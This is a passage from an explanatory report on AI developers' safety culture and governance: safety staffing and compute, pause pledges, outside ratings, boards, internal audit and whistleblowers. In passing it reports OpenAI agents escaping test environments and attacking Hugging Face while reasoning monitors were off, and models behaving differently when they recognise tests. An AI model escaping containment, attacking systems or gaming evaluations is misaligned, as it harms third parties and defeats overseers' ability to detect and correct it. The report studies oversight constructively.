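Both accounts were written after a disaster, which makes the path to it seem clearer than it was at the time. Engineers have to accept some anomalies to fly at all, and most accepted anomalies never kill anyone. The shuttle cases were different because NASA kept changing the limit to fit the latest damage. When a company grants an exception, it can guard against this by writing down what result would end the exception.

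An AI developer might let a model launch with one test unfinished because the previous launch went well without it. After several such launches, the test is optional in practice. In its lawsuit, California accuses OpenAI of continuing testing despite evidence that its safeguards were inadequate, which is a more serious charge.

### The cuts at Twitter

Growth slowly reduces a safety team's share of a company's staff, but layoffs can reduce it within a few weeks. Meta announced about 21,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March 2023, and trust and safety staff were among those who left. The best figures for a single platform come from Twitter (now X), which Elon Musk bought in October 2022. Australia's online safety regulator required the company to answer questions about its staffing and published the answers.

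X Corp. told the regulator that it had cut its global trust and safety staff by a third, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. Some groups were cut more deeply. The company had cut safety engineers by 80%, the moderators it employed directly by more than half, and public policy staff by almost 80%. Moderators can keep working through a queue with the tools they have, but engineers have to change those tools when abusers change their methods.

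The company's answers also showed that its responses to reports of hate had slowed, by 20% for public posts and 75% for direct messages. Hickey and colleagues (2025), in *X under Musk's leadership*, measured hate speech on the platform from the start of 2022 to June 2023. The weekly rate was about 50% higher after Musk bought the company than in the months before. But the rise began shortly before he took over, and the researchers said they could not attribute it to any particular policy.

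Several other things changed at the same time as the layoffs. Information Age reported that X reinstated more than 6,100 banned accounts in Australia alone, although it had suspended fewer than 200 of them for hateful conduct. The new owner also changed the rules and the system of verified accounts, and some users left while others joined. No similar platform made the same policy changes but kept its staff, so researchers can't isolate the effect of the layoffs. Slower responses are the easiest change to link to the layoffs, because fewer people were there to answer reports, while the rise in hate speech is much weaker evidence about staffing.

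### OpenAI's promise of 20% of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up the Superalignment team to find ways of controlling AI systems more capable than people. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models. Researchers who study large models can do little without it, so their compute allocation matters as much as their hiring budget.

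*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the Superalignment team received far less than the promised share. Kahn spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work. OpenAI gave the team an ordinary compute budget, reset every quarter. Researchers could request more between budget meetings, but managers routinely refused the Superalignment team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

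Nobody had defined how to calculate the 20%. One source said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. On the last reading, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise by May 2024, but it dissolved the team that month, long before the fourth year. daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent* reports a New Yorker finding that the team got 1–2% of compute. This fits Kahn's account but is second-hand.

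The promised compute would also have become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company grew, because the promise covered 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled every year, that allocation would have been only 5% of the total after two years.

Kahn's sources were anonymous, and most research groups want more chips than they get. But Jan Leike, who led the team with company co-founder Ilya Sutskever, publicly supported their account when he resigned, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Five sources told Kahn that the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever and other directors tried and failed to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. Either way, the team lost Sutskever, whose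 standing in the company it had relied on to argue for its share.

A more useful promise would set an amount of computing time for each quarter and specify who reports on whether the team received it. GovAI similarly suggests that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its published safety goals.

### Teams that OpenAI dissolved or merged

OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Their work was to continue within the company's broader research, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Goldman (2024). Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said at the time that they would put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about controlling later ones. Researchers can reasonably disagree about this strategy, because testing a real model produces evidence that theory cannot, but little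 of that evidence applies to a much more capable model that doesn't exist yet.

In October 2024 OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AI that matches people at most tasks. In February 2026 it disbanded Mission Alignment, a small group that explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and made the group's leader, Joshua Achiam, chief futurist.

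In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, as vice-president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the second time in less than two years that the company had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. The disputed changes to the Preparedness team came at the end of that month. In August the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Achiam had also left by then.

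According to CTech, OpenAI says the Preparedness changes integrate safety more deeply into development. The August pause on Astra partly supports this claim, and Constantin reports that nobody appears to have lost a job.

But repeated reorganisation disrupts safety work even when each change is reasonable. Staff have to relearn whom to ask for approval, and a new head needs time to build the standing that Sutskever had. A director could check whether a merger preserved the work by taking the old team's task list and asking who now does each task, how many hours they have for it and what they have finished since. If the tasks have gone to people whose main job is building the product, the company has lost most of its capacity to do them, even though they are still formally assigned.

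Some people who leave a company continue their work elsewhere. Leike went to Anthropic within weeks and continued similar research there, as did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder. Their departures weakened OpenAI's checks and may have strengthened Anthropic's.

### Headcounts and budgets

Recent counts of safety staff are hard to find, and the older ones come mostly from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety there remained. Fortune named eight researchers who had left, including Schulman. Kokotajlo's numbers are a critic's estimates, and they leave out staff who work on misuse, security and testing. A company that includes those staff can report a much larger total, so a headcount is of little use unless the source specifies which jobs it covers.

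Spending has grown in some places. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has committed an initial $25 billion to curing disease and what it calls AI resilience. In March 2026 it promised to invest at least $1 billion of this within a year. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, for its *AI Safety Index* (2026), that resilience includes independent testing, industry standards and basic safety research. The foundation has not said how much of the $25 billion will go to resilience.

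If even a small part of that money reaches independent testers, it could be more useful than another internal team, because outsiders don't depend on an executive's goodwill for chips. But it doesn't give internal reviewers more time before a launch, so a board that wants to know whether safety work is keeping up has to count that money separately from spending on internal safety work.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pause pledge

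Anthropic's pledge to pause was partly meant to keep safety work a priority as the company grew. Anthropic (2026) explains that it wanted to require safeguards for training and launching new models, which would make their importance clear to a "large and growing organization". The company believes this worked. To comply with its policy, it built better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons and, in May 2025, activated stricter protections.

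Anthropic originally wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind, as quoted by PC Gamer. The first version already included an exception for an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. A later version widened the exception to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. So the pledge had become much more conditional well before Anthropic removed it in February 2026. GovAI's researchers note that many people had taken the pledge as binding and that Anthropic had not corrected them.

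Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, it had expected the thresholds to be clear, but they turned out to have a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Second, governments had moved more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, the highest protections may be impossible for one company to put in place alone. Anthropic cites research by RAND, a policy institute, which found that security against the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible".

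Under the old policy, declaring that a model had passed a high threshold could force the company to stop work, so its staff had a reason not to declare it. Removing that penalty might make the assessments more honest.

The policy that replaced the pledge separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company keeps its existing protections whatever its rivals do. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared", and grades its own progress. GovAI's researchers disliked the change at first but later came to view it more favourably, because they thought it better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour. They still think the change makes the release of a dangerously risky model more likely. thezvi is more critical, reading the new policy as giving up firm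 barriers in favour of arguments that Anthropic itself finds reasonable.

The removal differs from what happened at NASA, because Anthropic announced the change, explained it and made it before reaching the levels that worried it most. The widening of the exception looks more like drift. The removal also means that an employee who joined in 2026 can't point to a written rule when asking for a launch to wait, as one who joined in 2024 could, and has a goal and a public grade instead. Publishing the grade puts some pressure on managers, but they can accept a bad one.

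Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that expert reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause. GovAI's researchers feared that other companies would use Anthropic's change as an excuse, but OpenAI had adopted its own clause about rivals ten months earlier.

### What outside ratings measure

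Those reviewers work on the AI Safety Index, which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, publishes about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition, the institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results on nine companies and sent each a survey. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew. They could weigh the 37 indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades within each of six areas and then averaged the areas.

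| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Score out of 4.3 | Safety frameworks | Governance and accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | B- | B |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | C | C- |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | C- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | D | F |
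| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | Not rated | F | 0.33 | F | F |

Letter grades make small differences look large. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and xAI would have avoided an F with another 0.05. A company could move by a grade if one reviewer changed their mind. The broad order is more informative, since the gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is well over a full grade.

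The Future of Life Institute's index is a better guide to what companies disclose than to how their staff behave. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify their claims and may undervalue factors that are hard to measure, such as safety culture. The indicator closest to staff behaviour covers whether employees feel able to report safety concerns, and it relies on leaders' behaviour, past incidents and outside evidence. No indicator counts safety staff, though the reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

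The institute also campaigns on the subject it rates. One indicator is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement that the institute organised, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The reviewers decide how much weight to give these two of the 37 indicators, but a company that opposes such a ban could fairly object to losing marks for not endorsing the statement.

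Staff stopped collecting evidence for the index on 3 June 2026, so the grades do not reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's reorganisation that month or its pause in August. A director who quoted the index that autumn was relying on evidence from the spring.

Other ratings are narrower. SaferAI, a risk-management non-profit, ranks companies' published safety frameworks and updated its ranking in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade frameworks, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than agreement between independent ratings would be. AI Lab Watch, a project by the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman that assessed what companies do to prevent catastrophes, was last updated in September 2025.

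### Measures a board could track

Directors can ask for figures that no outside rater has. The most useful ones show whether safety work is keeping pace with the company's growth, so the board needs them every quarter, with the same definitions each time.

| Measure | What to count | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety share of staff | People whose main job is safety, by type of work, against all technical staff | The share falls while reviewers' workload rises | Managers relabel product engineers as safety staff |
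| Safety share of compute | Computing time promised, delivered and refused | Refusals increase, or delivery falls short for two quarters | Routine product tests count as safety research |
| Review time per launch | Days between the final version and the decision, and hours of reviewers' work | The time falls with no new tools to explain it | An average hides one rushed major launch among many small updates |
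| Overrides and exceptions | Decisions against reviewers' advice, and how often managers renew each exception | Managers renew the same exception repeatedly | Reviewers stop objecting, so the count is zero |
| Departures | Leavers by team and length of service, compared with the whole company | Experienced safety staff leave faster than others | In a team of 20, two departures make 10% |
| Anonymous survey | Whether staff would delay a launch over a safety concern and expect support | Newer staff answer less confidently than veterans | People doubt that the survey is anonymous |

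The survey is the only one of these that measures culture directly, and splitting the answers by length of service shows whether newcomers are learning the norms. It should ask about events as well as opinions. A question such as "In the past six months, did you see a safety step skipped to meet a deadline?" is harder to answer with a slogan than one about whether safety matters. The company needs to combine small teams' results with those of other groups before reporting them, or managers will be able to guess who said what.

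Renewed exceptions deserve particular attention because of what happened at NASA. Twelve exceptions in a quarter could be twelve unusual cases, or one test that staff skipped twelve times. If staff keep skipping the same test, the company has changed its standard without deciding to, and the board should ask the safety team to either defend the new standard in writing or restore the old one.

Directors also need to agree in advance what they will do when a figure gets worse. They could set a minimum review time for major launches and limit the number of launches to what the reviewers can handle. A product manager who wants more launches then has a reason to support hiring more reviewers. Without the limit, extra launches leave the existing reviewers less time for each one.

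## Giving the board its own information

Most of the figures a board could track come from the managers whose work is being measured. Directors usually work part-time and read papers prepared by executives. They can overrule or dismiss those executives, but are unlikely to do so unless they learn something the executives did not choose to tell them. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, treats this as a principal–agent problem. The board is legally responsible for overseeing risk, but the executives know far more about it and may tell directors only what they think directors want to hear.

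### What Twitter's executives told its board

Peiter Zatko, a well-known computer security specialist, became Twitter's head of security in November 2020. The company dismissed him in January 2022. That July he sent a long disclosure to US regulators, and CNN and the Washington Post made it public in August.

Much of the disclosure concerned weak security, but Zatko also accused executives of misleading the board. According to CNN, he alleged that they told him to brief the board orally on his first findings instead of giving it a detailed written account, ordered him to present selected figures that suggested progress, and had a consulting firm's report edited to hide the extent of the problems. In one example, the board's risk committee heard that more than 90% of employees' computers had security software, but according to Zatko, nobody told the committee that the software was reporting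 serious faults on about a third of them.

Twitter replied that it had dismissed Zatko for "ineffective leadership and poor performance". It called his disclosure a false narrative, full of inconsistencies and lacking important context. A person familiar with his time at the company told CNN that Twitter had looked into several of his claims and found them unpersuasive.

The directors could not easily have settled the dispute themselves, because their sources were the head of security and the executives he accused. Someone who reported to the board and had direct access to the security software could have checked the figure about computers in an afternoon.

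### OpenAI's board in November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive. It said he had not been "consistently candid" with it, but gave the public no examples. Four of the six directors made the decision: Ilya Sutskever, who was also the company's chief scientist, and three people from outside the company, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

OpenAI's directors had often learned about the company by accident. Toner later said they found out about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Keach Hagey reported in the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that Altman had told the directors that the safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three new features. Toner asked for the paperwork and found approval for only one. A director heard about Microsoft's unapproved test of GPT-4 in India from an employee who stopped them after a board meeting.

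Another source was a 52-page memo about Altman that Sutskever compiled for the three outside directors. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said that most of the memo's screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and that he had not checked some of its claims with the people they concerned.

Within days, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Sutskever and Murati both signed it. OpenAI announced Altman's return less than a week after his removal. Of the directors who had voted to remove him, only D'Angelo stayed on the board.

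The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review what had happened. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the removal resulted from a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about product safety. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Toner disputes part of this account and says that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

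Schuett cautions that it is hard to tell what an internal audit function would have changed. The crisis also put a planned sale of employees' shares at risk, so they might have backed Altman whatever the directors showed them. But the directors had very little to show, because they had relied heavily on two executives who then supported Altman's return. With an internal audit function, they could have shown staff and investors a dated file of findings, which would have stayed the same after the executives changed their minds.

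### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, now controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change after OpenAI accepted conditions. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and campaigners critical of the reorganisation, counts 20 concessions and has checked OpenAI's record on them.

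Several of the conditions strengthen the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation's board. The committee can require the company to reduce a risk, and can halt a model's release. Its chair may sit only on the Foundation's board but can observe meetings of the company's board. The company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security. The company must also give the Foundation staff and resources free of charge, publish an annual report on progress towards its mission, and meet the attorneys general's offices regularly.

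At the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, the committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified that it had twice formally requested delays to models and had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said the company had not resisted. Nobody has revealed which models the committee delayed, for how long or why, so outsiders can't tell whether it prevented a dangerous release or waited a few days for a missing report.

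It is less clear how the committee would learn about a problem that nobody reported to it. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have their own staff. This is only weak evidence that they have none, because the agreement on staff and resources is private. But Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Foundation had no staff dedicated to safety research and described it as a "grantmaking organization". OpenAI has not said whether the committee knew, before the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, that the company's agents had already escaped from test environments.

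The company has also not published the contract that gives the committee its approval right, so outsiders don't know which decisions count as "safety and security". Training a model, testing it on internal systems and letting employees use it can all be dangerous before anyone proposes a release.

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. The attorneys general required that, by late October 2026, at least one director besides Kolter serve only on the Foundation's board. The two directors who joined in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, serve on both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

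In September Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. While working at OpenAI, he had helped invent a standard method of training language models, and he later founded a research centre that studies how to keep AI systems under control. His appointment meets the attorneys general's condition if he stays off the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He can question a technical report in a way that most directors can't, but only if he knows the report exists. Giving outside evaluators a right to appeal to the committee is one way to bring such reports to his attention.

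### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoints directors but doesn't run the company. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October for its stock market listing, the trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which pays nothing but lets it elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. Anthropic (2026) says they hold no shares in the company and are independent of its managers and investors.

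In October 2026 the trustees were Neil Buddy Shah, a global health executive who chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Chris Stubbs, an astrophysicist. One seat was empty. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left it in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nobody has shown that the prospect of the job influenced him as a trustee. But a trustee who may want to work for the company has a reason to avoid conflict with its managers, and a waiting period before such moves would remove doubt about whether this affected the trustee's decisions.

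Another vacancy mattered more for control. The Trust had not filled its fourth seat since Jay Kreps resigned in May, so in early October the board had three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders. The Trust had elected Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. Shareholders had elected Dario Amodei, the chief executive; Daniela Amodei; and Yasmin Razavi. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that the chief executive breaks ties. If the two groups had voted against each other, Dario Amodei would therefore normally have decided the matter.

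The Trust cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to act through the directors it elects, and replace them if they refused. This process is better suited to a lasting disagreement about the company's direction than to a dispute over a release planned for next week. The Trust's powers as a shareholder concern the board's membership and do not include a vote on individual models, although thezvi counts it among Anthropic's veto holders.

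People have long asked whether the company's owners could get rid of the Trust. The trust agreement was not public in early October. After the listing, the seven co-founders will jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, which exclude the election of the Trust's directors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, still concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. The trustees' backgrounds support this view, since none of the four is known mainly for AI safety research.

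The trustees need information as much as the directors do. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. A duty to notify is useful for events that lawyers can list in advance, but the list is unlikely to include staff quietly shortening a safety test.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee made up of Narasimhan and Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Narasimhan has relevant experience, because his company has to show regulators that its drugs are safe before it can sell them. But two directors with other responsibilities can't inspect much themselves. Because the Trust controls the board, Anthropic is also exempt from Nasdaq's requirement for an independent nominating committee, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei,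 on its nominating committee.

### Developers inside large listed companies

Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, and Meta, which develops its own models, are listed companies whose directors oversee advertising, data centres and many other products as well as AI. DeepMind negotiated for years for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. In 2024 Alphabet's shareholders rejected a proposal to add AI oversight to the charter of the board's audit committee.

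Founders hold most of the votes at Meta and Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chair and chief executive, can replace the company's other directors, so they would find it hard to dismiss him. At Alphabet, Larry Page and Sergey Brin could together outvote all other shareholders combined.

Meta's board has one unusually protected committee, whose independent directors Zuckerberg can't remove on his own. It oversees the company's privacy programme under a 2019 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator. The committee doesn't decide whether to release AI models, but the settlement shows that a regulator can limit a controlling founder's power over the people who check him.

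| Question | OpenAI's committee | Anthropic's Trust | Board of a listed parent company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes? | The Foundation's board | Trustees elect their successors | Shareholders, and founders hold most votes at Alphabet and Meta |
| What can it see? | Material for release reviews and answers to its questions; its chair can observe the company's board | Notices of certain actions and what the company reports | Papers from managers and reports from auditors |
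| What can it stop? | A release | No release directly, but it can replace most directors | Any project, in law |
| Who pays? | OpenAI supplies staff and resources | Trustees hold no shares; the funding arrangement is unclear | The company, partly in shares |
| What does it publish? | No regular account of its decisions | No regular public filings | What securities law requires |

OpenAI's committee has the most direct power over a release, and Anthropic's Trust has the strongest power over who sits on the board. Neither arrangement guarantees information that managers haven't selected. None of these bodies is publicly known to have permanently stopped a release, and the two delays Kolter described are the closest confirmed cases. A board may never intervene because its managers are good or because it never heard about the cases in which it should have intervened.

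### What internal audit would add

Internal audit, the third of the three lines, would give directors their own source of information. Schuett says its head, the chief audit executive, tells the board how far to trust the risk estimates it gets from the chief risk officer, the executive responsible for managing risk. For instance, the chief audit executive might report that the method behind an estimate is flawed.

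At an AI developer, auditors could start with the tests for dangerous capabilities. Schuett says these tests may mislead because staff may not test for a capability at all, laboratory results may not carry over to real use, the people running the tests may want the model to pass, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Auditors can compare the company's list of tests with other developers' lists, sit in when staff interpret the results, and challenge conclusions that seem too convenient. Auditors with the technical skill can also look for deceptive behaviour themselves.

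Auditors can also check whether the company follows its safety framework, since staff may avoid findings that would force a pause. They would read the documents, attend meetings and interview staff to find out whether staff took an assessment seriously or only filled in the form. They could also take confidential reports from employees. This is an unusual job for auditors, but they are suited to it because they report directly to the board.

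Auditors take up researchers' time and may delay a launch. Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in OpenAI's six months of tests on GPT-4, and that fixing them could have taken weeks or months more. He argues that such delays can also benefit the company, citing the 9% fall in Alphabet's share price after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. That example is weaker than it looks, because a safety audit would not necessarily catch a factual error in an advertisement.

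Senior managers can also gain influence over internal auditors who are formally independent. A chief executive can praise those who cooperate, question the competence of the others and offer a compliant head of audit a better job. The board can make this harder by setting the head of audit's pay and requiring its consent to any dismissal, but informal pressure will remain, so Schuett also wants outside auditors.

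The third limit is that the results depend on who does the work. Few people know both auditing and advanced AI. An experienced bank auditor may not notice that a test of a model was too easy. An AI researcher may see the flaw but not know how to gather evidence strong enough to answer a manager's objections. Schuett recommends hiring both and training each in the other's field.

Research on ordinary companies links internal audit to stronger controls and better fraud prevention. The evidence is mostly correlational, and well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors. Nobody has measured the effect at an AI developer. The main reasons for an AI developer to have internal audit are that directors need information, as Twitter and OpenAI illustrate, and that no other source inside the company answers to them.

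### Four choices in designing the function

A developer that wants internal audit has to decide what the auditors examine, who employs them, how often they audit and what information they can see. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) discusses the options for each decision.

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it or the way people make decisions about it. An audit of the model checks, for example, whether filters block dangerous answers under attack. It gives the most direct evidence of danger, but it needs scarce specialists, can hold up a release and goes out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. An audit of the surrounding systems covers access to the model's weights, monitoring and incident response. Ordinary security auditors can do much of this work, and the findings stay valid longer.

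An audit of decision-making is the cheapest of the three, and its findings stay valid longest because committees change less often than models. But a company can pass one and still be in trouble. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and written procedures but left a known software flaw unrepaired, and attackers exploited it in 2017. An auditor who read the procedures without checking the servers would have missed the flaw. A developer therefore needs some auditing at all three levels.

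In-house auditors know the company and can work inside its secure systems, but outsiders may see them as the company checking its own work. An outside firm can start quickly and has a tested method, but it knows less about the product, needs access to company secrets and may hope to sell the company other services. Monzo, a British bank, started with a fully outsourced audit function in 2018, moved to a mix of in-house and outside auditors, and had brought most of the work in-house by 2024.

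Gomez and colleagues favour a mix of internal and outside auditing for AI developers, in which an internal chief audit executive plans the work and brings in outside specialists for particular audits. Only the internal staff then need to see the most sensitive material. But an outside specialist who relies on the company's answers is partly trusting the people under review. When METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mainly on the company's responses to detailed assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying evidence.

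Auditors' professional standards require them to reassess a company's risks at least once a year, and the accompanying guidance suggests a quarterly review. High-risk areas usually get an audit every year and low-risk ones every two or three years. These intervals are long for companies that release a major model roughly every 110 days. In August 2025 Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people were still directing its model closely. By November it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did 80–90% of the work, so the risk rankings in an audit plan written that summer would have been wrong by winter.

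Auditing everything each quarter would take safety staff away from their work. Gomez and colleagues suggest annual audits as a baseline, more frequent ones after an incident or in the riskiest areas, and rapid reviews of six to eight weeks for unexpected problems. Software can check some controls continuously, for example by confirming that monitoring is switched on, but people need to check the software too.

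Auditors can work from policies and organisation charts, from internal reports, from interviews and incident records, or from the code, logs and test results themselves. Policies and charts are the safest to share, but auditors learn the least from them about what happens in practice. Each further kind of access makes the findings more reliable and creates another way for secrets to leak. A company can reduce this risk by giving auditors different levels of access, having them work in a locked-down environment, and limiting how long they have access and how much they can retrieve.

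If the head of security has the final say on requests for access, managers are again choosing what the board learns. A better rule would send every refusal to the board committee within a few days, with the reason in writing, and let the committee decide. If the committee agreed that a file was too sensitive for the whole team, it could let one senior auditor read it.

### One year's audit plan

Suppose a developer has six internal auditors who can each spend 40 weeks a year on audits, or 240 auditor-weeks in total. The board committee might approve a plan like this one.

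| When | Subject | What the auditors do | Auditor-weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | Release decisions | For each release in the past year, compare the dates of the final version, test reports, approval and first outside use | 30 |
| January–March | Board papers | Compare what directors received with the reports behind it | 15 |
| April–June | Access to model weights | With outside security specialists, look for former employees' accounts that still work and try to remove a dummy file | 40 |
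| April–August | Dangerous-capability tests | With outside specialists, repeat a sample of tests and confirm that staff tested the version they released | 50 |
| July–September | Monitoring of AI agents | Plant harmless warning signs and time how long staff take to respond | 40 |
| October–December | Earlier findings | Retest problems that managers report as fixed | 25 |
| As needed | Unplanned reviews | Carry out two rapid reviews after incidents or sudden gains in capability | 40 |

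The plan leaves a sixth of the auditors' time unassigned for unexpected problems. The audit of board papers is small, but it addresses Zatko's complaint most directly. An auditor would take a claim such as "92% of tests complete" and ask which tests were unfinished, what the completed tests found and whether anyone had removed a warning from an earlier draft.

The audit of monitoring would cover systems that only employees use. As Not For Private Gain notes, OpenAI has acknowledged that its software for monitoring models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations during which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Auditors could have exposed the gap beforehand by planting a warning sign and checking whether anyone noticed it.

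The committee would review the plan each quarter and bring work forward if the risks had changed. It would also meet the chief audit executive without other executives in the room. Before approving the plan, the directors could agree which findings would delay a release, so that they don't have to set that standard when a launch date is at stake.

### Whether any developer has such a function

No developer is publicly known to have internal auditors who test its safety framework and report the results to the board. Schuett found no sign of an internal audit function at the leading developers, though he acknowledged that they might have one they hadn't disclosed or call it something else. In December 2025 Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was independently checking developers' organisational controls or verifying that developers followed their own frameworks. The outside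 checks they described mostly covered particular model capabilities or information security.

Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft have internal auditors, as large listed companies generally do. These three have not made public what their auditors examine in AI development, and internal auditors traditionally work on finance and compliance. Anthropic has a team that tries to show how the company's methods for controlling models could fail. This resembles some of an auditor's technical work, but the team is a research team, and Anthropic has not described it as the board's own source of information.

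A stock market listing won't necessarily give a board its own source of information. The New York Stock Exchange requires its companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic has applied to list, does not. The attorneys general required OpenAI's board to have an audit and risk committee of independent directors. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation of the committee's existence or membership. OpenAI could address both in its first annual report on its mission, and could also say whether the committee has its own auditors and whether they have ever examined a decision to release a model.

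## Protecting employees who raise safety concerns

An audit plan covers the problems somebody thought to look for, and employees come across others while working. An engineer who runs a test knows whether its monitoring was on, and a researcher who trains a model may see it misbehave months before anyone outside the company can use it.

OpenAI staff warned the company early about both its testing and its security. Months before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two employees told executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to be quick to keep the models' releases on schedule. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, relays this account from a letter by twenty House Democrats, who cite the New York Times. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About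 Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who said staff had raised security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in 2022. OpenAI says it invests heavily in security. In both cases employees raised their concerns internally, but people outside the company learned of the warnings too late to ask what it had done about them.

### What keeps employees quiet

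Employees at AI developers sign confidentiality agreements, and broad agreements make it hard to tell which facts about a danger are also trade secrets. Much of their pay is equity that vests over several years, and they lose the unvested part if the company dismisses them. Those who work with outside researchers may not know how much they can tell them or which app to use.

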